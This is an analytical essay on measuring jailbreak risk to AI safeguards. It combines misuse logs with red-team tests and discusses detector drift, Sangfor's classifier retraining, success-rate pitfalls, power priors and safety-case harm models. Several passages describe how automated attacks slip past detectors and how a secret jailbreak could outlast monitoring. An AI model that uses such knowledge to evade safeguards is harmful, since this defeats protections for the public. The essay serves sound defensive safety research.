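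The estimate also assumes that future attacks come from the same source as past ones. The computer scientist Marcel Böhme has studied how this assumption fails in software fuzzing, which finds bugs by feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Good and Turing's estimate works well for fuzzers that generate each input without regard to earlier results. Other fuzzers keep any input that reaches a new part of the program and build further inputs from it.

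A bug might appear only when an input contains the right six-digit code. A fuzzer that guesses blindly has a one in a million chance of triggering it with each input. But if each correct digit in turn makes the program run a new piece of code, an adaptive fuzzer can keep the digits it has right and guess the rest, which takes fewer than 60 inputs on average. Its chance of triggering the bug with the next input rises from one in a million at the start to one in ten once it has five digits, even though every input so far has failed.

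Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz call this adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021). They found that estimates designed for non-adaptive fuzzers substantially understate the risk that an adaptive fuzzer will soon find a bug, so an engineer who relies on them may stop testing far too early.

The same bias affects a misuse log when attackers learn which parts of their requests trigger the safeguards. Their failures then bring them closer to success, and an average over the whole log gives too much weight to the early, clumsy attempts. A company can check for this by looking at when new types of attack first appeared. If 20 of the 25 types seen once occurred in the latest 1,000 attacks, at least 2% of those attacks introduced a new type, eight times the overall estimate.

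Looking at recent attacks does not help with new types that the monitoring misses. If the monitoring detects nearly all familiar attacks but only one in five attacks of new types, the true rate of new types is about five times the recorded rate.

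## How can logs and planned red-team tests correct each other?

A planned test covers only the attacks its designers think of, and real attackers often have other goals. Few test designers would have thought of the dating-app studio or the life scientists' platform in Anthropic's September 2026 collection. Logs also show when attackers change their methods and when safeguards stop innocent users.

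A test that counts only successful attacks misses users who are wrongly blocked. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard classifier that the Chinese security company Sangfor runs in front of its customers' AI models. On one new kind of request, the version deployed in March 2026 caught 97% of the harmful messages but also stopped 67% of the harmless ones. It would have scored well on such a test, even though most ordinary users with similar requests would have got no answer.

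Tests provide information that logs lack. Testers know how long they worked and which of their attacks succeeded, and a company can hire people far more skilled than its typical attacker. Tests can also correct the logs, since testers can plant attacks and count how many of the successful ones the monitoring misses.

Logs can correct the mix of requests in a test. In an invented example, a red team makes equal numbers of attempts at fraud, malware and weapons, and succeeds in 20%, 5% and 0.5% of them. The average success rate is 8.5%. If the log shows that 80% of real attempts concern fraud, 19% malware and 1% weapons, the average weighted by real use is about 17%. The logged mix is distorted, because it includes only attempts that the company recognised. The company should also report the weapons figure separately, since one success with weapons could matter more than thousands of frauds.

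### From a logged attack to a test set

Sangfor's procedure shows how a real attack can become material for both training and testing:

1. Someone notices that a kind of harmful request is getting past the classifier. A customer may report it, or software may find a group of at least 30 conversations whose meaning is far from anything in the training data.
2. Security staff confirm the problem and write a description, with at least 30 examples.
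3. Language models use these to write about 4,000 new examples, half of them harmful and half harmless. Other programs check the labels and select the examples that the current classifier finds hardest, along with some easier ones.
4. Sangfor trains a new classifier on the selected examples and those from earlier rounds.
5. It tests the new classifier on separate messages, mostly from real traffic. The classifier goes into service if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one.

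A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time. The same work used to take 40 to 90 hours by hand. Between April and June 2026, Sangfor dealt with 14 of 15 new threats this way.

The score, called F1, combines recall (the share of harmful messages that the classifier catches) with precision (the share of the messages it stops that are really harmful):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

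Ming and colleagues report F1 scores for six of the threats. Three were new ways of disguising a request, and three were subjects the classifier had not learned to block.

| New threat | Score just before training on it | Score just after |
|---|---|---|
| First disguise | 73 | 97 |
| Misinformation about territory | 25 | 99 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 70 | 99 |
| Help with gambling | 60 | 99 |
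| Second disguise | 87 | 98 |
| Third disguise | 69 | 97 |

### Why replaying old attacks overstates robustness

The table shows how replaying old attacks can lead a company to overestimate its defences against new ones. After five rounds of training, Sangfor's classifier scored between 96 and 99 on all five threats it had met so far. It scored 69 on the next threat, much lower than an analyst with only the earlier results might have expected.

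The scores before training are probably lower than they would be for a typical new attack, because Sangfor chose threats that had already got past its classifier. The scores after training reflect some real learning, because the final version also scored between 92 and 97 on attacks it had not been trained on, which came from academic papers and used the same three disguises.

Replaying logged attacks is still useful for checking whether an update has reopened an old vulnerability. If an old attack works again, the company knows the model is vulnerable to it. The company learns much less if the attack fails again, since attackers have probably moved on to other methods.

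Researchers outside the companies have had to look for real attacks in public collections. An early example, *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), drew on two sets of chatbot conversations. Its researchers took messages from conversations that a safety filter had flagged and kept the 16,854 that got a harmful answer from a model with light safety training. GPT-4 then found 105,438 uses of jailbreak tactics in these messages, and the researchers sorted these uses into 5,688 groups.

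The researchers combined these tactics to produce new attacks and a public training set of 262,000 requests and replies, including harmless requests that resemble attacks. The collection is good evidence of how varied users' tactics were, but not of how often they worked, because the researchers had discarded messages that failed against the weak model. A developer that trains a model on the set can no longer use it to test that model fairly.

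*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) studies how quickly jailbreak detection becomes outdated. The researchers write that user traffic from the companies would give the most accurate answer but that privacy restrictions prevent its use. They instead assembled about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless messages dated from February to December 2023. They simulated about 3,000 of the jailbreaks by drawing ten for each day from 76 originals on a website where people shared and voted on jailbreaks, favouring those with many votes or fast-growing support. Most of the other jailbreaks came from online forums.

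A detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. When Piet and colleagues retrained a detector every week, using its own classifications as labels, it missed 0.3% over the whole period and blocked one in 1,000 harmless messages.

The low miss rate largely shows that the detector recognised jailbreaks it had seen before, because each of the 76 original jailbreaks appears about 39 times on average, with a different harmful question each time. Piet and colleagues also tried two kinds of automated attack that were absent from the collection. Among the attacks that produced harmful answers, the retrained detector caught only 10% of one kind and 14% of the other.

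A second monitor caught 51% and 79% of the same attacks. It checks whether the suspicious part of a message also gets the model to answer other forbidden questions, so it depends less on familiar wording. A company could use such a monitor to find new attacks in its logs and then train the faster detector on them.

Detectors do better when a new attack resembles the old ones. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, removed one type of jailbreak at a time from the training data and tested their detector on the missing type. It missed between 0% and 8% of those jailbreaks, compared with 1.7% when the training data included every type. The 8% was for the type least like the others. All five types were English text written by people, which may explain why these results are much better than those for the automated attacks.

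These studies suggest that companies should divide logged attacks by type and date when they train and test a new classifier. If they divide individual messages at random, near-copies of the same attack will end up in both the training set and the test set. A company could instead train on everything logged before June, for example, and test on types that first appeared in June or later. This test would still leave out attacks designed to defeat the new classifier, because nobody had seen it when the logged attacks took place. Only people or programs attacking the current system can supply those.

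### Comparing success rates

Success rates from logs and tests are comparable only if both define success the same way. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using 50 harmful requests. One family of attacks had a success rate of 96.0% when any answer without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, but only 2.7% when a language model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing. On one of the models, 31 of 50 selected answers merely restated the request.

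The number of tries can affect the measured success rate as much as the choice of judge. Nguyen and colleagues sent the 50 requests to the model Llama 2 without any jailbreak. With one answer per request, none succeeded. With 100 answers per request, the stricter judge found at least one success for half of the requests, and an informal check by hand gave about 42%. A log in which each user asks once could therefore show no successes, while a tester who sent the same requests to the same model 100 times each could succeed at least once on about half of them.

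Changing the number and arrangement of tries even reversed the ranking of two attacks. The first led the second by 64% to 32% under the original settings, but trailed by 16% to 66% when the researchers limited both to five answers per request and gave the first fewer starting points. The samples were small, the models were old or small, and Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the full experiment. The exact figures may not carry over to current systems, but the effects are large enough to take seriously.

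A company could avoid much of this trouble by applying the same judge to logged and test replies, and by reporting success against the number of tries. In 2026, Anthropic compared an automated red-teaming system with its bug bounties under matching conditions, on the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers. Comparing results between companies is harder because, as Anthropic notes, there is no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is.

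### How useful is a jailbroken answer?

Some jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, so a company might treat a successful attack in its log as only a partial success. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how 28 jailbreaks affected the answers of five Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks came from bounty participants and expert red-teamers. The researchers applied them to harmless multiple-choice questions, mainly about biology, and compared scores with and without the jailbreak.

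Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its score on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting lost 7.7%. Stronger models were better at understanding requests that a jailbreak had made hard to read. Across all models, the loss was larger on the questions that needed the most reasoning (21.8%) than on those that mostly tested knowledge (12.0%).

An attacker can choose the best jailbreak, so the average loss overstates how much performance an attacker would give up. The strongest attack in the study, an automated one, lowered Opus 4.6's score by about 2%. In a separate test with 25 harmful biology requests, the same attack got 92% to 100% of exchanges past Anthropic's deployed classifier, depending on the model.

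Zhu and colleagues advise developers who argue that a frontier model is safe not to rely on jailbreaks making it meaningfully less capable. The advice is sound for question answering, though the study covers only one company's models. The advice may not hold for longer tasks. In a preliminary experiment where the model acted as an agent, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average.

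### Adding two million failures to a test

A planned test of the final version of Anthropic's classifier system found one weakness in 198,000 requests. Suppose a hypothetical log adds two million failed attempts and no known success. The combined rate then depends on how much weight each logged attempt gets. If each counts as one test request, the rate is 1 in 2,198,000, or 0.00045 per thousand. If each counts as a hundredth of a test request, the rate is about ten times higher, at 1 in 218,000, or 0.0046 per thousand.

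Statisticians call this kind of discount a power prior. For a given success rate p, the chance that n₀ logged attempts all fail is (1 − p) raised to the power n₀. The analyst raises this chance to a further power, δ, between 0 and 1. The result is the chance that δ × n₀ attempts all fail, so the log counts as a smaller number of test requests:

combined rate = 1 ÷ (198,000 + δ × 2,000,000)

| Weight δ | Test requests the log is worth | Rate per thousand | Upper end of 95% interval |
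|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0051 | 0.028 |
| 0.01 | 20,000 | 0.0046 | 0.026 |
| 0.1 | 200,000 | 0.0025 | 0.014 |
| 1 | 2,000,000 | 0.00045 | 0.0025 |

The company cannot determine the right value of δ from the log, because two million failures could mean that the safeguards are excellent or that the attackers were incompetent. It also needs k, the chance that a logged attempt succeeds divided by the chance that a test request does, and s, the fraction of successful attacks that the monitoring detects.

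If a test request succeeds with probability p, a logged attempt becomes a known success with probability k × p × s. The chance of seeing no known success in n₀ logged attempts is then about the same as the chance that k × s × n₀ test requests all fail. The weight is therefore

δ = k × s

A company could estimate k by running random samples of logged attempts and red-team requests against an older, weaker version of its system. Suppose, as an invented example, that 0.4% of the logged attempts and 8% of the red-team requests succeed, so k is 0.05. If the company also estimates from planted attacks that monitoring recognises a fifth of successes, s is 0.2 and δ is 0.01. The estimate of k may still be too high for the current system, because crude attacks that sometimes beat weak safeguards may never beat strong ones.

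A logged attempt could get zero weight because of how the test defines success. In Anthropic's test, a jailbreak counted only if it produced detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Someone who asks only one forbidden question cannot meet that standard, whatever the model replies, so the attempt adds nothing to the estimate unless the company tries the same jailbreak on the other questions.

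If the log contains a confirmed success, the company should count it in full, because a weak attacker's success is much stronger evidence about the system than a weak attacker's failure. The standard power prior would discount the success along with the failures, so with δ = 0.01 the rate would hardly change. But the calculation with k and s discounts only the number of attempts, so one known success gives a rate of 2 in 218,000, twice as high as before.

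### From effort to harm

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* takes this definition from a British defence standard. Clymer and colleagues give an example of a safety case that uses the effort measured by a red team to estimate harm. They consider novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

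Experts first estimate the number of such projects per year, a, and the average damage if one succeeds, D. They also estimate how long people are willing to continue, described by a probability density f(t), and the chance p(t) that a project of length t succeeds. The expected damage per year is

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The harm the AI adds is this figure with the AI minus the figure without it. Safeguards reduce that harm by making projects take longer. If a user makes Q useful requests a day to an unguarded model, r answers take r/Q days. With safeguards, they take r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests. The developer estimates E(r) from red teaming. The project reaches the same chance of success later, and some people give up.

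In an invented example, 100 people start a project each year, and each person who finishes has a 10% chance of causing the harm. Each person needs 60 answers and can use two a day, so the project takes 30 days with a model without safeguards. Evading the safeguards adds 60 days.

| Situation | Days needed | People who continue that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 120 | 2 | 0.2 |
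| AI without safeguards | 30 | 40 | 4 |
| AI with safeguards | 90 | 5 | 0.5 |

The guarded model adds 0.3 successes a year, and the unguarded one adds 3.8. If a public jailbreak cuts the extra 60 days to almost nothing, the risk rises nearly to the unguarded level, even if the log is still mostly refusals.

Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer continue red teaming after release. Testers look for jailbreaks on social media and black markets, as attackers would, and the developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours using newly discovered attacks. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed an agreed limit, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In one simulation, the risk crosses the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appears, so a month seems fast enough.

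However, the developer can respond only after it notices the jailbreak. In that simulation, it would have two months to do so. If a small group kept the jailbreak secret and the monitoring missed it for four months, the response would come too late. The daily updates would not help, since they use only known jailbreaks. The safety case therefore depends on how sensitive the monitoring is, which red teaming alone does not establish.

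Other parts of the case rest on expert judgement, which developers could check against logs. Experts judge whether the test requests resemble what attackers ask for, and estimate how many people start dangerous projects. If there were 500 projects a year in the invented example instead of 100, the guarded model would add 1.5 successes a year instead of 0.3. Logs could show that the experts' estimate of the number of projects was too low, but they would be poor evidence that it was too high, because some attackers never appear in them. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers in such a model are highly uncertain, and warn that the approach is hard to apply to harms that need only a few requests, because the developer would have little time to react.

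In its reports, Anthropic uses planned tests and deployment records for different purposes. When it introduced stricter safeguards in May 2025, its analysis of their effectiveness covered human red teaming, automated tests and the company's ability to respond to new jailbreaks. It promised to keep monitoring whether the safeguards were sufficient. Its February 2026 risk report lists threat intelligence, rapid response and later review of stored traffic among its measures against chemical and biological misuse.

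Anthropic's August 2026 risk report uses deployment records more directly. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's biological classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. The gap affected about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people. A later review flagged 1,197 of the exchanges and found no clearly concerning misuse.

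This is reasonable evidence that the gap did little harm, if the review could recognise misuse. But the 133 million exchanges should not be counted as resisted attacks. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, whose job was to rate answers, so probably few of them tried to misuse the models. The classifiers were also switched off, so the exchanges provide no evidence of how well the classifiers resist attack.
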